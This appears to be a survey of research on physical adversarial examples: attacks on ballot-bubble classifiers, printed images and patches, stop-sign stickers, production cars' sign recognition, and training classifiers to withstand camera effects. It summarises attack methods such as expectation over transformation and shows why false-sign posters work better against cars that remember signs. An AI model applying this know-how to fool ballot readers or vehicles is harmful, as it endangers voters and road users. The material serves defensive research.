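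| Classifier | File, 8/255 | Printed, 8/255 | File, 16/255 | Printed, 16/255 | Printed, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 0.226 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.812 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 0.984 | 0 | 0.962 | 0.804 |
| Twins | 0 | 0.842 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| CaiT | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0 | 0.136 | 0 |

At a bound of 16/255, the attack succeeded on every digital image for all six classifiers. After printing, it never fooled SimpleCNN or VGG-16, but it fooled CaiT on 86% of bubbles and the SVM on all of them. Resistance to the digital attack at 8/255 did not predict resistance to the printed attack at 16/255. CaiT resisted every digital attack at 8/255 while ResNet-20 and Twins resisted none, but CaiT did far worse than either on the printed images at 16/255.

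A linear classifier shows how robustness on files and on paper can differ so much. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so a perturbation δ changes the score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

After recapture, a smoother and weaker perturbation δ′ replaces δ in this sum. If the weights *w* switch between positive and negative from pixel to pixel, the best digital attack does too, and blur cancels most of it. If neighbouring weights are similar, the attack is a broad pattern, which blur leaves largely intact. A digital test measures only the sum with δ. The other five classifiers are not linear, but they can also differ in whether they respond to fine or broad patterns. The researchers judged by eye that the perturbations for the SVM and CaiT were the most noticeable of the six. These two also worked best when printed, although the study did not test why.

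The results for Twins are harder to explain. The model read every clean printed bubble correctly but only about 84% of the attacked ones, and this share barely changed as the bound rose from 4/255 to 64/255. ResNet-20 even did better at 32/255 than at 16/255. Mahmood and colleagues call such irregularities unexpected and note that their attacks did not account for noise from printing and scanning.

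The attacks also targeted only the classifier and did not account for the denoiser, so the high scores for the printed images show only that these particular attacks failed. The files went straight to the classifier, while the scans went through the denoiser first. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the denoiser's blur instead of the printer.

In the study's digital tests, a weak attack made ResNet-20 look more robust than it was. The model at first seemed to keep a robust accuracy of 0.647 with an attack limit of 16/255, and almost as much when the attack could change pixels without limit. No real defence could achieve the second result, because an unlimited attack can replace the whole picture. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic had left the attack without usable information. After the researchers corrected the attack, robust accuracy fell to 0 even at 4/255.

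In a follow-up study of other kinds of attack, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial ballot bubbles to test four classifiers. The most effective attacks on the digital images limited either the largest change to any pixel or the L2 distance. After printing and scanning, the most effective attacks limited either the L2 distance or the total of all changes, depending on the classifier. An attack that limits only the total can concentrate its changes in a few pixels. A laser printer probably reproduces a few dark specks better than a faint grey tint, which would explain the result. Kamal and colleagues conclude that future attacks and defences for ballots need physical tests.

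In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attacks in which the attacker can only submit images to the classifier and see its answers. On files, three of the attacks cut the CaiT classifier's accuracy to about 50% with imperceptible changes, and the other eight left it at 95% or higher. The researchers then printed and scanned 20,000 adversarial bubbles and found that the gap between results on files and on paper was even larger than for attackers with full knowledge of the classifier.

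### Attacks that allow for the printer

None of the ballot attacks in the 2025 study used information from the printed page. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested one that does. They repeated Kurakin's experiment with six photographs, a colour laser printer and a recent phone. They measured the progress of an ordinary attack on the image file, and that of a printing-aware version on photographs of printouts. The table shows how many of the six pictures the classifier still recognised under a many-step attack. Before any attack, it had recognised five, both as files and on paper.

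| ε | Ordinary attack, file | Ordinary attack, printed | Printing-aware attack, file | Printing-aware attack, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With changes of at most 4 steps, the printing-aware attack made the classifier fail on every printed picture. It would have seemed the weaker of the two attacks in a test on the digital files, because the classifier still recognised half of them. Digital tests can therefore underestimate a physical attack as well as overestimate one.

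The experiment used only six pictures, so the result at 4/255 depends on three images where one attack succeeded and the other failed. The printing-aware attack was also developed and tested with the same printer and phone, so the experiment does not show whether its printouts would fool a system with a different camera or viewing angle. Even so, it shows that imperceptible changes can survive printing.

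*Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that covers 12 image classifiers and compares five attacks, each designed to produce one chosen wrong label. The researchers printed 100 adversarial images per attack at a width of 10 cm and photographed them from 10 cm away. On ResNet-50, a network used to develop the attacks, four existing methods succeeded on 84% to 88% of the digital files but only 37% to 46% of the photographs. The researchers' own method fell only from 100% to 87%. It blends in features of the target category that classifiers still recognise under noise, so its changes look more like picture content than faint static.

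That method was much less successful on networks not used in its development, with average success rates of 44% from 10 cm, 38% from 20 cm and 22% at an angle of 45°. Not knowing which classifier is in use therefore reduces an attacker's success further than printing and photographing the image alone.

Recapture lowered the 12 classifiers' average accuracy on clean images from 75% to 62%, a bigger drop than in Kurakin's experiment. *Improving the Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (2021) tests 1,000 printed images and also reports a large loss of accuracy from recapture itself, so it limits rotation to 15°. Its attack, designed to tolerate rotation and changes of size, did better than three others at each camera position. When recapture causes so many errors, the rate at which an attack produces a chosen label is more informative than the total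 number of errors, because a poor photograph is unlikely to produce that label by chance.

An earlier paper, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), designs adversarial examples to work from many views at once. It notes that Kurakin's photographs were taken nearly straight-on, and presents a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle from many directions.

### Printed patches

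A patch attack changes only one area, such as a sticker, but can change it by any amount. Many patches lose most of their effect when printed, although they should survive printing better than faint changes do. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) designed patches to hide five objects from two detectors. They measured each detector's confidence, a number from 0 to 1, first with the patch added to the image file and then with the patch printed as a sticker and captured by a camera half a metre away.

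Average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one. Printing therefore preserved about a quarter of the effect:

(0.97 − 0.90) / (0.97 − 0.66) = 0.23

The objects differed widely. For one of the detectors, YOLOv3, the results were as follows.

| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
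| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The printed patch kept about half of its effect on the cup and almost none on the stop sign. It seemed to make the plant slightly easier to detect. Confidence is only an indirect measure of success, because a detector reports an object whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the cup and the plant from YOLOv3 but nothing from the other detector, and the printed patches would have hidden nothing from either.

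Biton and colleagues attribute the weakening of the patches to inaccurate printed colours and changes from one camera image to the next. They used a professional printer that costs about $35,000, yet over 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. Between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78% of pixels differed. These percentages count even a one-step difference in a pixel's value, so they are a poor measure of how much each cause weakened the patches.

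The researchers then developed patches directly on the object, projecting each version onto it and recording the result with a camera. In one example, a detector identified a cup with full confidence when it had a printed sticker but failed to detect it at all under a projected patch. The method worked best on light surfaces with a strong projector, and the object must stay still.

A newer patch design seems to lose less of its effectiveness when printed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates after printing and camera capture, both on printed pictures and in real scenes. Biton's results cover two older attacks with standard settings, so they do not establish a limit for all patches.

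### The missing tests of defended classifiers

The two main defences in research on digital attacks are adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and certified training, which aims for answers that are provably stable within ε. Few published experiments have tested printed adversarial images on classifiers with either defence, and there appear to be none for certified classifiers.

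Wang, Chou and colleagues printed their adversarial images, but they tested their defences only on files. The defences were adversarial training and purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input. In those tests, the attack still produced its chosen label more than half the time. Acharya and colleagues propose adversarial training as one defence for ballot classifiers. Mahmood's denoiser was trained to undo the effects of printing, without any adversarial bubbles, so it was not a defence of this kind.

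The results of the missing tests are hard to predict. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint, fine patterns, which recapture often removes anyway, so it might help less with printed images than with digital files. It could also help more, if it made the network less sensitive to the broad patterns that survive recapture.

For a certified classifier, part of the answer follows from arithmetic. Let a perturbation change each point of the object by at most ε, and let the camera only blur the image, with positive weights *k* that add up to one. No pixel in the captured image can then change by more than

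Σ k · |δ| ≤ Σ k · ε = ε

If the classifier reads the captured clean object correctly with a certificate for ε, the certificate also covers the captured altered object, as long as the alteration stays within ε after capture and the two images are otherwise identical. Real equipment breaks these conditions. A gain of 1.5 turns a change of 8 steps into 12, sharpening amplifies edges, and dithering can turn a change of a few steps into a black dot. Two photographs also never have the same noise. The certificate might still hold often enough to be useful, but only tests on printed objects can show whether it does.

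### Where the protection ends

Recapture is an obstacle to an attacker who calculates a faint pattern for one classifier, prints it without further adjustment and has only one attempt. It protects best when the software also straightens the page and converts it to black and white. It gives no protection when the attacker can submit a file directly. Graese and colleagues acknowledge this exception, giving the example of people who change the amount on a deposit into their own account.

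An attack that usually fails after recapture can still matter if a few successes are enough. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a close election. Suppose 45% of voters choose candidate A, 43% choose B and 12% leave the race blank, and every ballot has an altered bubble for B. If the classifier misreads one altered bubble in ten, B gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots, and a tenth of A's voters appear to have voted twice. If 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway and lose their vote, A drops by about 1.4 points, and B wins by 44.2% to 43.7%. The classifier in this example has a robust accuracy of 90%, which would count as excellent in most research on digital attacks.

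Average success rates also understate the risk when an attacker can choose which pattern to use. Blank bubbles on a ballot are meant to be identical, so a pattern that has worked once after printing can be reused, although scanning noise varies. Similarly, an attacker can test a poster or sticker at home before using it.

Repeated views of an altered sign offer less protection than they would if the errors were independent. Graese and colleagues considered a car that photographs an altered sign 30 times and reads each frame correctly with a probability of 90%. Assuming independent errors, they calculated that the chance of misreading half the frames is about one in a million, though the correct figure under their assumptions is about one in 28 million. The errors are not independent, because all 30 frames show the same sign with the same alteration. If one altered sign in ten fooled the classifier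 in every frame and the other nine never did, accuracy per frame would still be 90%, but the attack would succeed on one sign in ten.

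## Physical attacks on road signs, from research models to commercial cars

A car photographs a road sign from many positions as it approaches, so an alteration that works from only one of them is of little use to an attacker. In 2017, researchers altered stop signs and caused errors in research classifiers from nearly every position they tried. A broad test on production cars, presented in 2025, found that sign attacks were far less successful.

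### Eykholt's stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They used a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign, and graffiti-like stickers on a real sign.

The researchers built two classifiers. One, trained on 17 types of American sign, identified 91% of its test images correctly. The other, trained on the German signs in GTSRB with American stop signs in place of the German ones, identified 95.7%. The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away and up to 60° to the side. They also filmed some of the signs from a car approaching at up to 32 km/h. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled with the researchers' chosen speed limit.

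| Alteration | Classifier | Photographs | Video from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers with the words "love" and "hate" | American signs | 67% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The word stickers failed mostly at close range. They did not cause the intended misreading in four of the five positions at 1.5 m, but they did in all seven positions at 4.6 m and beyond. The letters were broad enough to stay visible at a distance, where finer detail is lost.

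Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image by hand around the sign. When they cropped more loosely and partly at random, the abstract stickers made the American classifier read the sign as the chosen speed limit in 70% of images, and the German classifier in 60%. The main objection to the experiment soon became that a car must find the sign by itself, without hand-cropped images.

### Optimising over many views

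The principle behind such attacks is called expectation over transformation. Instead of looking for a change that fools the classifier in one image, a program looks for one that works on average over many simulated views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* gives the general form. In the notation of the acquisition model, where *w* is the original object and *w′* the altered one, the program chooses *w′* to maximise

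average over A of [ log P(target | A(w′)) − λ · distance(A(w′), A(w)) ]

The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen wrong label, the second penalises visible change, and λ sets the balance between them. The program cannot calculate the average over all possible views, so it draws a random batch of distances, angles, brightness levels and noise, adjusts the pattern slightly to suit that batch, and repeats with a new batch.

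Averaging over views favours broad patterns. If a pattern lightens and darkens alternate columns of pixels, a shift of one pixel swaps light and dark, so a change that helps the attack in one view weakens it in the next. A patch 20 pixels wide still covers 95% of its original area after the same shift, so its effect hardly changes.

In a simulation with 1,000 pictures, a classifier gave altered images the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random views. It labeled the 3D-printed turtle mentioned earlier as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a printed baseball as an espresso in 59. An attack that has to work across a wider range of views requires a larger change to the object.

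Eykholt and colleagues used a similar average but included real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, because simulations can miss physical effects. They also confined the changes to chosen areas of the sign and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

### The dispute over distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera defeats these attacks. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO, a widely used detector, found a stop sign.

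| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast one-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack (a search for smaller changes) | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack hid more than half of the signs that YOLO would otherwise have found at 0.5 m, but it made almost no difference at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues also drove towards altered signs with a camera on the windscreen. In one case the detector mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames but was right in the rest. They concluded that a car could correct such errors by a majority vote over frames.

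However, YOLO found so few unaltered signs at 1.5 m that an attack could hardly reduce detection further. The attacks were also calculated for single images, without averaging over views. Although distance weakened some patterns, it strengthened a coarser one designed against a sign classifier. In a test on 30 images, the classifier recognized altered signs 70% as often as unaltered ones at 0.5 m, but only 23% as often at 1.5 m.

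Expectation over transformation countered the original argument by including changes of distance and angle in the calculation. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the Illinois group then ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

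They attributed this to the cropping. Cutting an image closely around the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier. A detector draws its boxes less precisely, so the pattern appears in a different place within the box each time. It also has more pixels to use than Eykholt's 32×32 images provide, and it can use the surroundings of the sign.

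Two months later, members of the same group did fool a detector (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They designed three stop-sign posters by averaging over frames from several videos, then tested the posters first by inserting them into video files and later by printing them. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN found the sign.

| Poster | Inserted into video files | Printed and filmed | Real sign nearby |
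|---|---|---|---|
| 1, large changes | 1% | 65% | 58% |
| 2, large changes | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| 3, extreme changes | 3% | 37% | 74% |

All three posters worked as digital images, but only the most heavily altered one had a clear effect when printed. The comparison may understate the posters' effect because the real sign nearby was smaller and so harder to detect from a distance.

Lu and colleagues also tried two simple defences that remove fine detail, either by shrinking and then enlarging the image or by smoothing it. Each restored detection of all ten signs that had been attacked as single images, but detection rates for the third printed poster were still far below normal, at 34% and 41%. This matches the earlier calculation, in which blur erased fine patterns and left broad ones almost intact.

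Eykholt's group replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). YOLO divides a scene into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so the researchers had to lower the stop-sign score in all 1,805 boxes at once. They also randomly varied the sign's position and size in the simulated views. Outdoors, at distances up to about 9 m, YOLO missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with their poster and 63.5% with their stickers. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to design the attack, missed the sign with the poster in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

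Changing the distance and angle defeats many attacks designed for a single view, as Lu and colleagues first argued, but it is less reliable against attacks designed for many views, which need changes that anyone can see. YOLO still found the stickered sign in more than a third of the outdoor frames, and whether that would protect a car from the attack depends on how the car combines the frames.

### Four production cars

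In a study presented at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars are four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers do not reveal which four and call them C1 to C4.

The researchers tested only hiding attacks, using a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They chose Eykholt's method and two later ones, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. All three had worked in the physical world on networks other than the one used to design them. This property, called transfer, is essential for attacking a commercial car because its software is secret. The researchers designed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six sets of stickers per sign. They had to rebuild all three methods from the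 published descriptions, but their versions did about as well as the originals or better in comparable tests on research detectors.

The tests took place on the roof of a car park. Each car started about 50 m from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, three times for every set of stickers. An attack on the speed-limit sign succeeded if the dashboard did not show the limit as the car passed, and one on the stop sign succeeded if it showed no stop sign before the car reached the sign.

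| Car | Sign | Sets of stickers that worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The missing combinations are functions that the cars do not have. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run.

The two successful attacks, Eykholt's designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. Each failed on the same car when designed on the other detector, and neither worked on C2's speed-limit function. FTE failed in every combination, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed car. In total, 2 of 30 combinations worked (6.7%), whereas the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on research models.

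Three runs provide little evidence about any one combination. If an attack worked 63% of the time, it would still fail all three runs in about 5% of such tests. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, because the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed on all 84 of their runs.

It is less certain how many other cars would behave the same way. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and models within a brand may use different cameras or software.

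### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues discovered the memory for signs mentioned earlier while investigating the low success rate. They displayed a sign in front of a parked car for one or three seconds, then hid it for up to a minute. When they drove past the place where the sign had been, C2, C3 and C4 still treated it as present on every run. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections between frames, typically drops an object within three seconds. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, which the researchers call spatial memorisation.

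Suppose a sign is in view of a car's camera for the last ten seconds of the car's approach. An attack works perfectly for the first five seconds and not at all for the last five, so its average success is 50%. If the attack hides a real sign, it fails because the car recognises the sign in the last five seconds. If it imitates a sign that does not exist, it succeeds because the car has already stored the false sign.

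The same reasoning works with probabilities. Divide the approach into *m* periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let the attack succeed in period *i* with probability *fᵢ*. If the periods are independent, then

chance that a real sign stays hidden = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ
chance that the car registers a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

For five periods with equal probabilities, the results are as follows.

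| Success in each period | Real sign stays hidden | Car registers a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If a single frame is enough for the car to memorise a sign, five seconds of video at 20 frames per second give it 100 chances to do so. An attack has to work in 99.3% of frames to keep a real sign hidden on half of all drives. A false sign that the network detects in only 1% of frames would register on 63% of drives.

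As with the earlier example of 30 photographs of one altered sign, the errors are not really independent. If every period had the same outcome, both kinds of attack would succeed at the single-period rate and memory would make no difference. Real drives probably fall between full independence and identical outcomes, so these formulas exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of attack.

Memory explains only part of why the hiding attacks failed. C1 resisted all six sets of stickers without remembering stop signs, and two sets fooled C2 even though it remembered them. The scoring may explain some of C1's resistance, since an attack counted as failed if the dashboard showed a stop sign even briefly. Differences between the cars' secret networks and the public detectors probably matter too.

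### From frames to complete drives

Wang and colleagues used the formulas to reassess attacks on research networks, with printed stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 m. They measured the success rate in each of six 5 m stretches and raised it to the power

d / (n · v · t)

where *d* is the 30 m distance, *n* the number of stretches, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time needed to memorise a sign. This exponent is the number of memory periods in one stretch. The researchers averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times from 0.05 to 1 second. In the table, "own network" means the network used to design the attack, and "other networks" is an average over six that the design did not use.

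| Hiding attack | Own network, per frame | Own network, per drive | Other networks, per frame | Other networks, per drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Eykholt's attack loses so much because it usually fails at close range. It hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, where the car would have had time to memorise the sign. Two of the attacks score higher per drive on unfamiliar networks than on the ones they were designed against, probably because they had no such weak range on a few of the six networks.

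The correction has the opposite effect for false signs. On its own network, the version of SIB that imitates a stop sign had only about a third of the hiding version's success rate per frame, but its calculated rate per drive was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding version's. On other networks, its rate per drive was 64.2%, about five times the hiding version's. Refining another false-sign attack raised its success rate from under 70% of frames to over 80%, but added only about two percentage points per drive because the simpler version already reached 98.2%.

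These per-drive figures are calculations, and they depend heavily on how long a car is assumed to need to memorise a sign. At 30 mph, Eykholt's attack on its own network would succeed on about 15% of drives if that time were one second, but on only 2% if it were half a second. Wang and colleagues showed that one second is enough for three of the cars, but did not measure the minimum.

### Sunshine at walking pace

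All the car tests took place between 1 and 4 pm on sunny days, within a narrow range of brightness. This made the runs comparable but left out most of the acquisition effects that could help or hinder an attack. Motion blur at 5 mph is a sixteenth of its value at 130 km/h. In the earlier example of a 10 ms exposure at 20 m, it falls from 6 pixels to less than half a pixel, and the much shorter exposure in bright sunlight would reduce it further. Noise would also have been low. The tests therefore cannot show whether rain, dusk or higher speed would weaken the stickers or make the real sign easier to hide.

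The slow speed also made it harder to hide the sign for the whole approach. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, and about three seconds at 35 mph. If an attack independently has a 90% chance of succeeding in each second, it has a 10% chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach at 5 mph and a 73% chance at 35 mph. Hiding attacks might therefore work better on a road than they did on the roof, even without any effect from blur.

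The study did not test false signs on the cars, nor attacks like Eykholt's original one, which replace one sign with another. In a replacement attack, the speed limit the driver sees would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading in memory or overrides it with a later one from the last few metres.

### Later claims of better transfer

The most relevant later study did test production cars, but only with false signs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design posters that people see as logos or street art but a detector recognizes as a particular sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such an image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

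The researchers drove two cars past 60 cm posters, ten times for each arrangement, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. The posters imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, for one of the cars, a warning of children crossing. The cars displayed the false sign on 97% of passes. Between runs, the researchers moved each car away and cleared its memory so that one success could not carry over to the next. They recorded only what the dashboard or central screen displayed, so the result does not show that either car would have braked.

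This is far above the 6.7% that Wang and colleagues found for hiding, as expected from spatial memorisation. But the two studies used different attacks, signs and perhaps cars, so memorisation may not explain the whole difference. Poster design also matters. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, SIB's false stop sign fooled its own network in 98.6% of images but seven others in only 0.5% to 20%. The new posters fooled the same eight networks in 42% to 100% of images.

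The car tests again took place on a sunny afternoon, but Ma and colleagues varied the light when they filmed posters from distances of up to 30 m for a research detector.

| Light | False stop sign, share of frames | False 5 km/h sign, share of frames |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

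Darkness weakened the stop-sign poster considerably, especially at long range, but hardly affected the other poster. Ma and colleagues argue that a car with memory would still register the false stop sign at night. The formula gives 96% for five independent periods at 47.8% each, but they did not drive a car past the poster in the dark.

The claim from April 2026 is based only on research models. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes a patch that hides objects in general, with vehicles and people as the main examples. The tests used three public detectors, a driving simulator and printed patches in real scenes, but no production car. The paper shows example images from the physical tests but gives no success rates for them.

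Even the digital evidence of transfer comes from only one of the three detectors, because the patch's designers had optimised it on the other two. On that detector, SSD, the patch lowered mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, to 32.1 on a standard set of photographs. The score was 56.9 with a plain grey patch and 37.5 with the best older attack in the comparison.

Eykholt's method still works on newer research classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four networks, two of them transformers, classified photographs of the sign taken from four distances between 0.8 and 4.6 m. They were wrong in 10 of 16 cases, even though the bars had been designed to fool other models. After a new form of training, they were wrong in 4 of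 16. A car at 50 km/h covers the longest of these distances in a third of a second.

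## Training classifiers to withstand camera effects

Every photograph has some blur, noise and uneven light. Developers can prepare a classifier for these effects by changing the images it learns from, or they can repair or discard poor images before classification. Both approaches often work well on simulated effects, but fewer studies have tested them on real photographs.

### Training on simulated captures

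The simplest method passes clean images through an acquisition model with random settings and trains the classifier on the results. Training then searches for the network that minimises

average over objects w and settings of A of [ loss(f(A(w)), y) ]

where the loss is a penalty that grows as the classifier *f* gives less probability to the right label *y*. Developers of text readers have worked this way since the early 1990s, when they began to simulate the defects of printers and scanners.

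In *Persian Pixel*, Mahdi and Malik (2026) rendered 343,246 images of printed Persian text in seven typefaces and added random combinations of more than 25 kinds of damage, including blur, noise, shadows, stained paper and ink that spreads beyond the stroke. Persian depends heavily on fine detail. Four of its letters share one shape and differ only in their dots, so blur that merges or erases a dot can turn one letter into another. Mahdi and Malik did not train a text reader on the images, so the benefit of this mixture of damage is still unknown.

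Developers mostly choose the range of each setting by judgement. Rotations in *Persian Pixel* typically stay within 5° either way, which suits a page on a scanner. Hand-held photographs can tilt further, and a rotation of 20° was among the most damaging in the receipt experiment described earlier. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) simulated only one to five faulty pixels per image because real sensors rarely have many.

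One can also calculate the range of blur for training images from geometry. For the earlier car at 130 km/h with a 10 ms exposure, motion blur grows from 5% of the sign's width at 50 m to 24% at 10 m, so training images for that camera should cover at least this range.

Including even a small share of damaged images in training can help. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a network trained only on clean images classified about 20% of images correctly under Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised accuracy to over 80%. As the blurred share grew, accuracy on clean images fell, especially with strong blur.

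Training on one kind of image damage may not help with other kinds. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) describes networks that received extra training on either blurred or noisy photographs. Each network improved on the kind of damage it was trained on, but its accuracy on the other kind barely changed.

A network can also specialise too much in one level of image damage. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, to every training image. The network then did best at almost exactly that noise level and worse with either more or less noise.

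The reason is that random noise of a given σ has almost the same total size in every image. For *n* pixel values, its L2 distance is close to

σ · √n

The images in this experiment had 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values, so the distance between a clean image and its noisy version was about 2.77. That distance rarely varies by more than 4%, so the network had almost no practice with weaker noise. Adding noise to only half of the images in each training batch solved the problem. Average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage was 85.0% with half of the images noisy and 80.5% with all of them noisy.

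### Learning the changes from photographs

Blur has a simple formula, but snow and dusk do not. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train an image generator to imitate such changes. It learns from two collections of unlabelled photographs, such as dark signs and bright signs. Given a photograph *x* and a few numbers δ that set the conditions, it produces a new image G(x, δ) that should show the same sign in different light. The classifier then trains on the worst conditions the generator can produce:

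minimise the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(f(G(x, δ)), y) ]

Finding the exact maximum is too slow, so three substitutes were tested. The first uses random conditions, the second tries several at random and keeps the worst, and the third adjusts δ step by step to increase the loss.

They tested these methods on real photographs of German road signs from GTSRB and of house numbers from street scenes. In each test, the classifier's labelled training photographs were dark or low in contrast, and its test photographs were bright or high in contrast. The table gives accuracy.

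| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Random conditions | Worst of several | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, dark to bright | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Signs, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |

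Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports different figures for two of these tests. On the brightness test with signs, the ordinary classifier was about 50% accurate, and the new methods added 10 to 20 percentage points. On the contrast test with house numbers, accuracy rose from about 30% to nearly 60%. The size of the gain therefore depends on experimental details, but it is large in both versions.

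Even the best result on signs, 69.4%, would be far too low for use in a car. But the tests deliberately put the classifiers at a disadvantage by giving them no labelled photographs from the conditions in which they had to work. A developer who has labelled photographs of bright signs can add them to the training set.

A generator is more useful for conditions that are hard to photograph. Robey and colleagues trained generators on clean and severity level 2 images from CURE-TSR, a collection of signs with simulated weather, and tested classifiers trained with those generators on level 5 images. In level 5 haze, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled level 2 images. The gains for snow, rain and loss of colour were between 8 and 11 percentage points.

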